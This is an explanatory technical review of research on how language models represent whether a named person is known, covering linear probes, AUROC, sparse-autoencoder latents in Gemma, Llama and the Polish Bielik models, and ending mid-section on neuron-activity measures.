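# Where and how linearly language models encode whether a named person is known

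## How a model reads a name, and how "known" is measured

A large language model has learned a lot about some people and nothing about others. This difference shows up in its activations, the numbers it computes internally to answer a question, before it has written a word. Researchers mostly measure the difference with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input and sorts names into known and unknown. The interest is partly practical, because a model asked about someone it has learned nothing about may decline to answer or make something up.

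Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, compare the questions "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" James is a famous basketball player. Brown doesn't exist, but his name is plausible enough that this can't be told from the wording. Any difference in how the model represents the two must therefore come from what it learned in training or from some quirk of the spelling. The probe uses only the activations at one point in the question, not the birth date or the model's answer, to predict whether the name is known or unknown.

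### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name is split into four tokens that each mean little on their own: *Piet*, *ro*, *Men* and *nea*.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-2 7B, for instance, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Every layer makes two additions to the vector. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then works on that one token's vector alone. In symbols:

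$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention added, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP added. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so researchers call the running total the residual stream, and most probes take it as input.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares the directions in this space to sliders, each recording how strongly some property is present. In the paper's idealised example, a model reads "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head carries *Michael* to the position of *Jordan*, where an MLP combines the two into a single Michael Jordan feature. That feature retrieves associations stored in the weights, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Another attention head carries these to *plays*, where the model produces the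 next word.

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at *Michael* can't yet distinguish Jordan from Jackson. The last token of the name is the first position where the whole name is available, which is the basic reason for reading activations there.

### What happens at the last name token

The experimental evidence goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, and saved every activation. Then they ran each prompt again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's name, which tends to make the model answer wrongly. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, the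 noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single vector at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP contributions at that position had a much larger effect than attention (6.6 points at their peak against 1.6). Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

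Geva and colleagues traced information through GPT-2 and GPT-J. When they blocked the final position from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. They also translated the vector at the last name token into the 50 vocabulary items it pointed to most strongly. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list at layer 22 included *football*, *NFL*, *retired* and *quarterback*. In the upper layers, close to half of such items also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2, switching off a run of early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. They also saw the copying step in GPT-2, where for 68% of queries at least one attention update to the final position had the answer as its top item. The two teams differ somewhat on where the facts enter, with Geva and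 colleagues putting more weight on the early MLPs.

Before any of this, the model has to combine the tokens of the name. In GPT-J, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a strong effect of attention in the earliest layers at the last subject token, and suggests that the model is probably recognising the name there and chunking it into a unit. Ferrando and colleagues found early attention heads doing this merging in Gemma 2 as well. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) report signs of it in Llama in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained probes to recover, from a token's vector, the identity of that token and the ones just before it. On most tokens this works for many layers, but on the last token of a name the information disappears early, as if the model had replaced the fragments with the whole name.

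Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models and found the familiar pattern in GPT and Llama, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, early attention at the last subject token contributed more than the MLPs did. The last subject token therefore matters across these families, but there's no strong reason to expect a layer number from one family to apply to another.

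This tracing is limited to facts that the model gets right, because a fact that the model lacks leaves nothing to trace. The subjects also include Iron Man and the Chromecast alongside Joe Montana. So the account describes what happens at the end of a *known* name, often not a person's. Feucht and colleagues say they left open what happens with people who aren't famous. Probes are the main tool for finding out what the vector looks like at the end of a name like "Wilson Brown".

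### Probes and AUROC

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation vector by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b, \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)}}$$

The vector $x$ comes from one layer at one token and has $d$ entries. Training on labelled names sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The second formula, the sigmoid, turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1 that we can treat as the probability that the name is known. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer and plot how well each does.

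The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen known name gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Suppose a probe gives three known names 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unknown names 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of one known and one unknown name, the known name scores higher in all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

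AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same probe gets four of the six names right, because the scores 0.4 and 0.6 fall on the wrong sides. A cut-off of 0.35 would get five right. A high AUROC therefore means that a good threshold may exist, but it doesn't show where that threshold is.

### Why only held-out names count

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared 42 famous athletes with 42 invented ones in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The smallest Bielik represents each token with 1,536 numbers, so a linear probe has 1,536 weights to fit only 84 labels. Unless the vectors line up in a very unusual way, the probe can fit any labelling of the training names perfectly, even one assigned by coin toss. Perfect separation in training is therefore not evidence that the model encodes whether a person is known.

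A probe should be judged on names it was not trained on. Brzezinka used five-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on four fifths of the names, scores the remaining fifth, and rotates until every name has a score from a probe fitted without it. Choosing the best of thirty-odd layers can still inflate the result, because the best layer will look good partly by chance. So Brzezinka also picked the layer on one random half of the names and measured AUROC on the other half, repeating this 200 times, and shuffled the labels to see how high a score chance alone could produce. For the smallest model, AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.991 to 0.977. Held-out testing can still miss flaws in the name lists. The test names come from the same lists as the training names, so if every invented name shares some oddity of spelling, a probe that has learned the oddity will score well.

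*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's activations show which entity a mention refers to, such as whether a bare "Obama" means Barack or Michelle. The same problem with dimensions came up here, because the clustering measure gave almost perfect scores to purely random vectors once they were long enough. The researchers therefore compressed the vectors to 20 dimensions, where random ones no longer score well, and trained a linear classifier on 80% of the data. It reached an F1 of about 0.9 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1.0 is perfect). The data covered 7,877 entities of all kinds, including people, and the models were GPT-2, Mistral 7B and three Llamas. Performance peaked early, about a fifth of the way up the stack (a relative depth of 0.2), which is layers 6 to 8 in Llama-2 7B.

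Two features of the set-up probably improve the early layers' results or the overall score. The model read each sentence twice and the vector came from the second reading, so it could reflect words that come after the name. The compression method also uses the entity labels to choose its dimensions, so the test is clean only if the method was fitted without the test mentions. More importantly, telling two known people apart, such as LeBron James and Michael Jordan, is a different task from telling a known person from an unknown one, such as Wilson Brown. Still, if a model has largely identified who a name refers to by a fifth of its depth, it wouldn't be surprising to find a signal for whether it has learned about that person at around the same depth.

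### Where separation begins and where it peaks

Reports of "the layer" that encodes a signal often confuse the layers where a score rises with the layer where it peaks. In the Bielik models, the probe's AUROC climbs steeply between 15% and 30% of the depth and then stays near its maximum almost to the last layer. The best single layer in the smallest model is layer 20 of 32, but on such a flat curve the location of the peak is largely noise, and the location of the climb is more informative. The peak is informative when a curve rises and then falls, as Sakata and colleagues' clustering scores do in Llama-2 7B.

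The choice of token matters as well as the layer. Brzezinka's main figures come from the last prompt token, several tokens after the name. Separation was nominally higher at the last name token, but Brzezinka preferred the more conservative position because a rare string of letters can disturb the activations at the name regardless of what the model has learned. Attention has to carry information about the name to the end of the prompt, so if anything, separation rises at a later layer there than at the name itself.

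### Sparse autoencoders, and what "linearly encoded" means

A sparse autoencoder analyzes the same vectors without labels. It is a separate network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Each direction belongs to a latent, a unit that is active on some inputs and exactly zero on the rest. Because only a few latents may be active at once, many of them come to represent something a person can name. Ferrando and colleagues searched for latents that fire on known names but not on unknown ones, or the reverse, and scored each by the difference between the two firing rates. Because a latent's direction is learned without labels, unlike a probe's, a latent that separates known from unknown names well is harder to attribute to overfitting. Overfitting is still possible, because the search for the best latent in a large set uses the labels.

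A model encodes familiarity linearly if known names tend to lie further along some fixed direction in activation space than unknown names do, so that one flat boundary separates most of them. The direction needn't match any single neuron. It needn't be unique either, because activation space has so many dimensions that quite different sets of weights can separate the same names about equally well. It may also track something correlated with familiarity, such as how common the spelling is. A successful probe doesn't show that later layers use the direction. Testing that requires an intervention such as steering, in which researchers add the direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes. A failed linear probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it might be encoded in a form that no flat boundary can separate.

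### Two ways to decide who is "known"

A probe is limited by the quality of its labels, which researchers commonly get in two ways. Some test the model and sort names into *known* and *unknown*. Others compile lists of *famous*, *obscure* and *invented* people by hand, regardless of what the model has learned.

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the model for several attributes of each. They called an entity known if the model got at least two right and unknown if it got every one wrong, and discarded the rest. As they acknowledge, a model can guess an attribute of someone it has learned nothing about, and it can miss the facts in the test while having learned others. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) treats the second error as a known failure of closed questions: a model that recognises a person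 through one fact scores zero when the question is about another. It instead uses a single open question that supplies the person's role, affiliation and field, and gives credit only for specific facts beyond those. Discarding the in-between cases also leaves the probe with only clear ones, while real questions can involve either kind.

Lists avoid the guessing problem and give every model the same names. Brzezinka's famous athletes include the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and the invented ones have names in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". But fame is only a proxy for what a model has learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared models' recognition of entities with two measures of prominence. Judging by its examples, most of the entities were not people but things like universities, journals and museums. Recognition had a correlation of 0.50 with the number of Wikipedia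 language editions that link to an entity, and 0.77 with English page views on a subset of 78 questions. Squaring these correlations suggests that prominence accounts for between about a quarter and three fifths of the variation in recognition.

The mismatch between a list's labels and what a model knows can be large when the list is reused on other models. Brzezinka tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on the same Polish athletes, and the models answered fully correctly about only 3 and 7 of the 42 famous ones. Gemma may still recognise some of the others, because the judge required five correct answers out of five, and a model can recognise Lewandowski yet credit him with a world title he never won, as small Bielik models did. But some of the 42 were probably close to unknown to Gemma. A probe that gives those names low scores is penalised under the list's labels, even though a good measure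 of familiarity should score them low.

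## Latents in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 that fire on known or unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues avoided this mismatch by testing each model to label the names, so each model had its own set of known names. They searched for latents mostly in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, and repeated the search on Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Of the four kinds of entity in their data, only the basketball players are people.

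### Players, films, cities and songs

The Wikidata sample held 7,487 players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. The attributes for players were birthplace, birth date and teams. Films had six attributes, including director and cast, and cities and songs had four each. The researchers turned each fact into a sentence for the model to finish, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They checked the completion with fuzzy string matching, which tolerates small differences in wording.

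The players all come from Wikidata, so even the unknown ones are real people. Leo Barnhorst, for example, is unknown to Gemma 2 2B, and the chat version outputs Berlin, Germany, as his birthplace. Invented players such as Wilson Brown appear only as illustrations.

Players seem to be the hardest of the four types for small models. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) used the same types with a different labelling rule, and counted 1,286 of 4,208 player samples (31%) as known to Gemma 2 2B, compared with 67% for films. For Pythia 12B, a larger but older model, the share for players was 16%.

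Ferrando and colleagues split the entities into training (50%), validation (10%) and test (40%) sets. They ran the model on each prompt and saved the residual stream in every layer at the last token of the entity's name. The word "player" or "movie" comes before the name in these prompts, so the model has already read the entity's type when it reaches that token.

### From an activation vector to a latent

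For the Gemma models they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that covers every layer of Gemma 2. An autoencoder of this kind has two halves. The encoder turns a residual stream vector $x$ into a long list of latent activations $a(x)$:

$$a(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(xW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

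Each latent has its own column of weights in $W_{enc}$, its own offset in $b_{enc}$ and its own threshold in $\theta$. If a latent's threshold is 2 and its weighted sum comes to 1.9, its activation is 0. If the sum comes to 2.1, its activation is 2.1. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = a(x)W_{dec} + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$, the $j$-th row of $W_{dec}$, is the direction that belongs to latent $j$. Training minimises

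$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active latents, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the network use fewer of them.

The encoder makes each latent a linear probe with a threshold, which fires when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a fixed number. If a latent fires on most known names and few unknown ones, the model encodes the difference linearly, at least to the degree that the latent separates the two groups.

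### The separation score

For each latent, Ferrando and colleagues computed the share of known names on which its activation is above zero, $f^{known}$, and the same share for unknown names, $f^{unknown}$. The separation score is the difference:

$$s^{known} = f^{known} - f^{unknown}, \qquad s^{unknown} = f^{unknown} - f^{known}$$

Suppose a latent fires on 850 of 1,000 known players and on 100 of 1,000 unknown ones. Its rates are 0.85 and 0.10, so its score as a detector of known players is 0.75. A latent that fires on every name or on none scores 0. There are far fewer known players than known films, but this doesn't bias the score because each rate is a share of its own group. A small group does make the estimate noisier.

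The score also converts to AUROC. If we use only whether the latent fires, and count a tie between two names as half a win, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s$$

The example latent's separation score of 0.75 converts to an AUROC of 0.875, so the score is better than it may look next to AUROCs from probing studies. The conversion ignores how strongly the latent fires, and accounting for that could raise or lower the AUROC.

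### Choosing latents that work for all four types

A latent with a high score on players might be a detector of famous basketball players and nothing more. The researchers wanted latents that respond to familiarity in general, so they scored each latent separately on players, films, cities and songs and kept its lowest score. Then they picked the latent with the highest of these minimums across all layers:

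$$\text{known entity latent} = \underset{l,j}{\arg\max}\; \min_{t}\; s^{known,\,t}_{l,j}$$

The layer is $l$, the latent is $j$ and the entity type is $t$. They chose the unknown entity latent by the same rule with $s^{unknown}$. With made-up scores for two latents, the choice works like this:

| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
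| B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The rule picks B, even though A is much better on players. So the latents the paper focuses on aren't necessarily the best ones for personal names. The best latent for players scores at least as high on players as the chosen one, whose score on players is at least its minimum.

The researchers also ran the latents on random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, and excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of the tokens. This removes latents that respond to a common feature of text that happens to be more frequent in one group of names.

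The high scores that the paper describes are from the training half, and with so many latents to choose from, some will separate the training names by chance. A rough calculation suggests that chance can't account for much. If 400,000 latents have nothing to do with familiarity and each group has 1,000 names, the difference between a latent's two firing rates has a standard deviation of at most about 0.022. The largest of the 400,000 differences would typically be 4.7 standard deviations from zero, or about 0.1. To be chosen, an unrelated latent would also have to separate the names by chance for all four entity types at once. Smaller groups would raise the 0.1 figure, but not to anything like 0.5.

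### Where in the model the latents appear

In Gemma 2 2B, the scores of the best five latents per layer rise through the early layers, peak at around layer 9 of 26 (a relative depth of about 0.35) and then level off. Ferrando and colleagues report the same pattern for each of the four types, including players. The lowest score across types also rises towards the middle of the model. They read this as a hierarchy, with specialised and less accurate latents in the early layers and general ones in the middle.

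The paper plots the scores as curves without printing the peak values. On most of the plots the axis is marked up to 0.8 and stops short of 1.0, so the best latents appear to separate most names but not all. By the conversion above, a score of 0.8 would be an AUROC of 0.9. The paper's most direct evidence about people comes from Gemma 2 9B, for which it also plots firing rates on players alone. Some latents there fire almost exclusively on known players, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones.

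The max-min selection picked latents deeper than layer 9. A later audit, *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), lists the two in Gemma 2 2B as latent 7957 at layer 13, for known entities, and latent 11898 at layer 15, for unknown ones. Plots in the original paper show the layers for the other models. The last two columns of the table give results from a check on new songs, described below.

| Model | Layers | Known latent: layer (relative depth) | Unknown latent: layer (relative depth) | Known latent fires on new songs | Unknown latent fires on new songs |
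|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 13 (0.50) | 15 (0.58) | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 22 (0.52) | 21 (0.50) | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | about 13 (0.41) | about 15 (0.47) | 13.4% | 76% |

All six are near the middle of their models, but the curves are too flat for the exact layers to mean much. The second and third best latents are more spread out. In Gemma 2 9B, those for known names are at layers 33 and 30, and in Gemma 2 2B, those for unknown names are at layers 9 and 10. The agreement between Gemma and Llama is more meaningful than the individual numbers, because different teams built the two sets of autoencoders with different architectures.

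The information also probably becomes available before the layer-9 peak, because the separation score measures each latent separately. If an early layer has one latent for famous American players and another for famous European ones, neither will score well alone, but a linear probe could add them together to separate known names from unknown ones.

The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* offers some weak support for this. It uses transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. The post reports 106 features, concentrated in layers 4 to 10, that are active for Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names. With so few names, many of the 106 may fit this pattern by chance. Switching them all off changed the model's predictions less than switching off 535 random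 features.

A replication on a larger model fits the original findings better. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best single latent, at layer 31, distinguished known from unknown entities of mixed types with an AUROC of 0.814, though the 95% interval is wide (0.731 to 0.898). The signal again peaked in the middle layers. A linear probe scored higher than the latent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Vicentino doesn't give a figure for people alone.

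### "Michael Joordan", "Wilson Brown" and 283 new songs

The paper illustrates the two Gemma 2 2B latents with pairs of phrases. The known latent fires on the first phrase in each pair, and the unknown latent fires on the second: "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Joordan", LeBron James and Wilson Brown, San Francisco and "Anthon", *12 Angry Men* and "20 Angry Men", and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the made-up "Turquoise Submarine".

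"Joordan" alone would be weak evidence that a latent detects unknown names, because a latent that detects misspellings would also fire on it. "Wilson Brown" is stronger evidence because its spelling is ordinary. So is "20 Angry Men", which differs from a famous title only in its number. These examples were selected, so they show what the latents can do but not how often they do it.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on sentences written by a language model about other kinds of things. Some were about real companies, apps and landmarks, or people from outside sport (Isaac Newton, Charles Darwin and Michelangelo). Others were about invented fantasy characters and places, such as "King Zephyrion" and "the Myroskian Sea". They take the results as a sign that the latents are highly general. The evidence for people is thin, because the sentences include only a handful of names, all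 either extremely famous or extremely strange.

A better check used 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. The models can't have learned about these songs, so labeling them unknown doesn't depend on the models' answers. As the table above shows, the unknown latent fired more often than the known one in all three models, by 47 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B, 33 in Gemma 2 9B and about 63 in Llama.

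The unknown latents in the Gemma models still did not fire on almost half of the songs. Song titles are a hard case because a new song can share its title with an old one or with a common phrase, and the researchers acknowledge that some titles may overlap with the training data. That could also explain why the known latent in Gemma 2 9B fired on 22% of them. But in Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the new songs activated neither latent, so when one is inactive, the other is not necessarily active. If the unknown latent does not fire on a name, that is only moderate evidence that the model knows the name. Nobody has published the same check for people who became famous after the cutoff, which would be more relevant here.

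### What the labelling does to the scores

Discarding everyone about whom the model got exactly one fact right makes the task easier. In a made-up example with 100 players, 30 are known, 50 are unknown and 20 fall in between. A latent fires on 85% of the known players, 10% of the unknown and half of the middle group. Without the middle group, its separation score is 0.75. If the middle group is counted as known, the firing rate on known players falls to 71% and the score to 0.61. Including the middle group will generally lower the score unless the latent treats partly known people just like the known or just like the unknown.

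Lucky guesses work the other way. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the names labelled known are really unknown, and a share $\delta$ of those labelled unknown are really known, then random errors of this kind shrink the score:

$$s_{measured} = (1 - \varepsilon - \delta)\, s_{true}$$

With 5% of one group and 10% of the other mislabelled, a latent that tracked familiarity perfectly would score 0.85. Mislabelling could therefore explain some of the gap between the published curves and a perfect score.

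How often lucky guesses make an entity count as known depends on its type, because the same rule applies to all four types but the number of questions varies. If a model has learned nothing about an entity but guesses each attribute correctly 10% of the time, it will get at least two right for about 3% of players (three attributes) and 11% of films (six attributes). The opposite mistake is more likely for players. A model that can recall half of the facts about an entity will miss all three player questions one time in eight, but all six film questions only one time in 64. Among players, the model has probably learned something about more of those wrongly labelled "unknown" than there are players labelled "known" through lucky guesses.

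Systematic errors are a bigger worry than either of these. A model may guess a birthplace from the sound of a surname, or a team from a nationality. Players whose names lead to correct guesses would then be counted as known, and a latent that responds to such names would score high without tracking whether the model has learned anything about the person.

### Spelling and predictable tokens

Unknown players may also have rarer surnames than known ones, in which case a latent could separate the groups by spelling alone. The latents might also track how predictable each token is, which the researchers call the token likelihood hypothesis. For example, "James" is close to certain after "LeBron", but "Brown" is not especially likely after "Wilson".

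To test this, the researchers ran the three models on FineWeb, a large body of web text, and compared each latent's activation at a token with the probability the model had given that token. The correlations were tiny. For Gemma 2 2B they were 0.067 for the known latent and 0.000 for the unknown one, and the highest figure for the other two models was 0.062. The researchers also found no substantial link with the predictability of the surrounding text. They concluded that predictability alone can't explain the latents.

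The conclusion is reasonable for the unknown latent, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they look for the known one. A latent that almost never fires can't correlate strongly with anything that varies across all tokens. If we treat the latent as simply on or off, the correlation is

$$r = \Delta\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of tokens on which it fires and $\Delta$ is the difference in average token probability between the tokens where it fires and the rest, in standard deviations. The known latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on 0.6% of tokens, which makes the square root about 0.077. A correlation of 0.067 then implies that $\Delta$ is close to 0.9. In other words, the latent tends to fire on tokens that are much more predictable than average. For the unknown latent the same arithmetic gives a difference of roughly zero, although the researchers do mention that token probabilities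 tend to be somewhat lower where unknown latents fire.

None of this shows that the known latent is a predictability detector. The last token of a famous name is predictable because the model has learned about the person, so a latent that tracks familiarity would also fire on predictable tokens. Correlations over general web text can't separate the two explanations. Comparing known and unknown players whose names end in equally predictable tokens could distinguish them, and would take fairly little compute.

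The best evidence against the spelling explanation comes from the Bielik models, where Brzezinka trained probes to separate famous athletes from obscure ones. All the names were real and had ordinary Polish spelling, but the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. Unusual spelling is therefore unlikely to produce most of the signal in general, although the latents in Gemma and Llama could still respond to it.

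### A latent that fires before wrong answers

The results so far come from the end of the name. Ferrando and colleagues also looked just before the answer, for latents that distinguish questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong. They used chat models and left out questions the model declined to answer. They took the activations from the word "model" in Gemma's chat format, which marks the start of the model's turn and is separated from the answer only by a line break. By that point, attention can bring in information from the whole question as well as the name.

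The selection resembled the earlier one, but with a measure of how strongly a latent fires instead of how often. For each latent they compared its average activation before correct answers with its average before errors, using a t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{correct} - \mu_{error}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{correct}/n_{correct} + \sigma^2_{error}/n_{error}}}$$

For each group, $\mu$ is the mean activation, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $n$ the number of answers. A latent that fires more before errors gives a negative value, and values further from zero mean a clearer difference between the groups. They again favoured latents whose weakest result across entity types was strong, and chose them on the training set.

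The main result is for Gemma 2B IT, a chat model from the first Gemma generation, not Gemma 2 2B. An autoencoder was available for one layer, the 13th of 18. On test questions, the chosen latent separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. With a cut-off tuned on the validation set, its F1 was 0.72. In ordinary text, the latent fires most strongly on passages about things that nobody knows or has disclosed, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Ferrando and colleagues therefore call it an "unknown" latent, but it's in a different model from the unknown entity latents above and at a different token.

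The test excluded players because Gemma 2B IT refuses almost every question about them, which left too few answers to sort into right and wrong. The 0.732 therefore covers only films, cities and songs, and is not direct evidence about questions on people. The test also left out refusals, so it covers only questions the model answered. If the model refuses mostly when it is most uncertain, the clearest cases are missing, and the latent could do better on the full range of questions.

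The researchers found similar latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where they had autoencoders for layers 10, 21 and 32 of 42. The best two were at layer 32, a relative depth of 0.76, compared with about 0.5 for the entity latents in the base version. This fits the expectation that the signal appears in later layers at the end of the prompt than at the name, but three layers are too few to locate it with any precision.

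It's also unclear how much of the 0.732 AUROC comes from the latent tracking whether the entity is known. Models make more mistakes about entities they don't know, so a latent that only carried the known-or-unknown signal forward to the end of the prompt would predict errors to some extent. An appendix plots the latent's activations separately for errors on known and unknown entities, but the paper gives no AUROC for known entities alone, which would show whether the latent predicts errors beyond what name recognition already does.

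## Famous, obscure and invented people in the Bielik and Gemma 4 models

The evidence about people in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 comes almost entirely from real basketball players. Brzezinka's study of the Polish Bielik models adds writers and musicians, and compares invented people with famous and obscure ones. Much of the study is devoted to ruling out other explanations for a high probe score, such as chance and unusual spelling.

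### Four models and 504 names

Brzezinka compiled 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four domains: athletes, writers, musicians and, for contrast, cities. That gives 504 questions per model. Questions about people take the form "Kim jest Robert Lewandowski? Odpowiedz jednym zdaniem." ("Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence."). Questions about cities begin with "Czym jest" ("What is") instead, and this small difference turns out to matter. Brzezinka screened the 168 invented names against real people and places, but a few may still match obscure ones. This would have little effect, because the models are unlikely to have learned about those either.

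The four Bielik models have 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters and come from two model families, Qwen and Mistral. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (*Bielik v3 Small*, 2025) built the two smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with a new Polish tokenizer and training text that was about four fifths Polish. The 11B model is an enlarged Mistral 7B. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (*Bielik 11B v3*, 2026) kept Mistral's tokenizer, and 54% of their training documents were Polish. Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues (*Bielik-Minitron-7B*, 2026) made the 7B model by removing a third of the 11B model's parameters and training the remainder to imitate the 11B model's predictions. Any comparison between the two smaller models and the two larger ones is therefore also a comparison between Qwen and Mistral.

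### What the last prompt token leaves out

Brzezinka took the main measurements at the last prompt token to limit the influence of odd spelling. The same words follow every person's name, so the question ends in the same token whether it is about Lewandowski or the invented Lewandowicz. Before the first layer, the vector at that token is identical for both. Any later difference there must come from the name, through attention.

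At the last name token, by contrast, the vector starts out representing a fragment of the name itself. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested how well this starting vector alone separates real from invented things in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They used 50 questions about real things and 50 about invented ones, mostly places and facts, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The length of the name's input vector, before any layer had run, distinguished real from invented with 83% accuracy.

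Reading at the last prompt token makes the influence of spelling less direct but doesn't remove it completely, because attention can carry information about spelling to the end of the prompt. The comparisons between lists have to account for the influence that remains.

### The linear probe

At the best layer of each model, the cross-validated AUROCs for famous against invented names were:

| Model | Athletes | Writers | Musicians | Cities |
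|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With 42 names on each side, there are 1,764 pairs of one famous and one invented name. An AUROC of 0.991 means the probe puts about 16 of these pairs in the wrong order. Each cell is based on only 84 names, and Brzezinka advises against interpreting differences between models smaller than about 0.05. All the differences in the table are smaller than that, so the table shows no trend with model size.

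The steep climb between 15% and 30% of the depth spans roughly layers 5 to 10 of 32 in the smallest model and layers 8 to 15 of 50 in the largest. In all four models, the layers from a relative depth of 0.34 to the end reach at least 90% of the model's best AUROC.

This is early for a signal that has to travel from the name to the end of the prompt. Galeone and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 2B, where a probe at the last prompt token separated their real and invented entities perfectly from layer 5 of 26 onwards (a relative depth of 0.19). The best single latents in Gemma 2 2B peaked later, at about 0.35, even though Ferrando and colleagues read them at the name itself. A probe can combine many weak clues that no single latent captures, which probably explains part of the gap. Telling famous people from invented ones is also easier than telling known players from real but unknown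 ones.

Relative depth is a rough guide to the stage of processing in the Bielik models. The Bielik team built the 50-layer Bielik 11B by stacking two overlapping copies of the 32-layer Mistral model, so many of the middle layers started out as duplicates. They enlarged the 4.5B model in a similar way. A relative depth of 0.2 in Bielik 11B is therefore not quite the same stage as 0.2 in a model built without duplicated layers.

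### Concentrated and spread-out activity

The probe has to learn its weights from labelled names. Brzezinka also tried two measures with no weights to learn, which depend only on how evenly activity spreads across the neurons of one MLP. The smallest Bielik has 8,960 such neurons in every layer. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at the last prompt token, that neuron's share of the total activity is

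$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

and the two measures are the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which comes from physics, and the entropy $S$:

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If an MLP has four neurons and all four activations are 5, each neuron's share of the summed squared activations is 0.25. The IPR is then 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. If the activations are 9, 3, 3 and 1, their squares are 81, 9, 9 and 1, and the shares are 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The IPR rises to 0.67 and the entropy falls to 0.65. The effective number of active neurons is 1/IPR, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.5 in the second.

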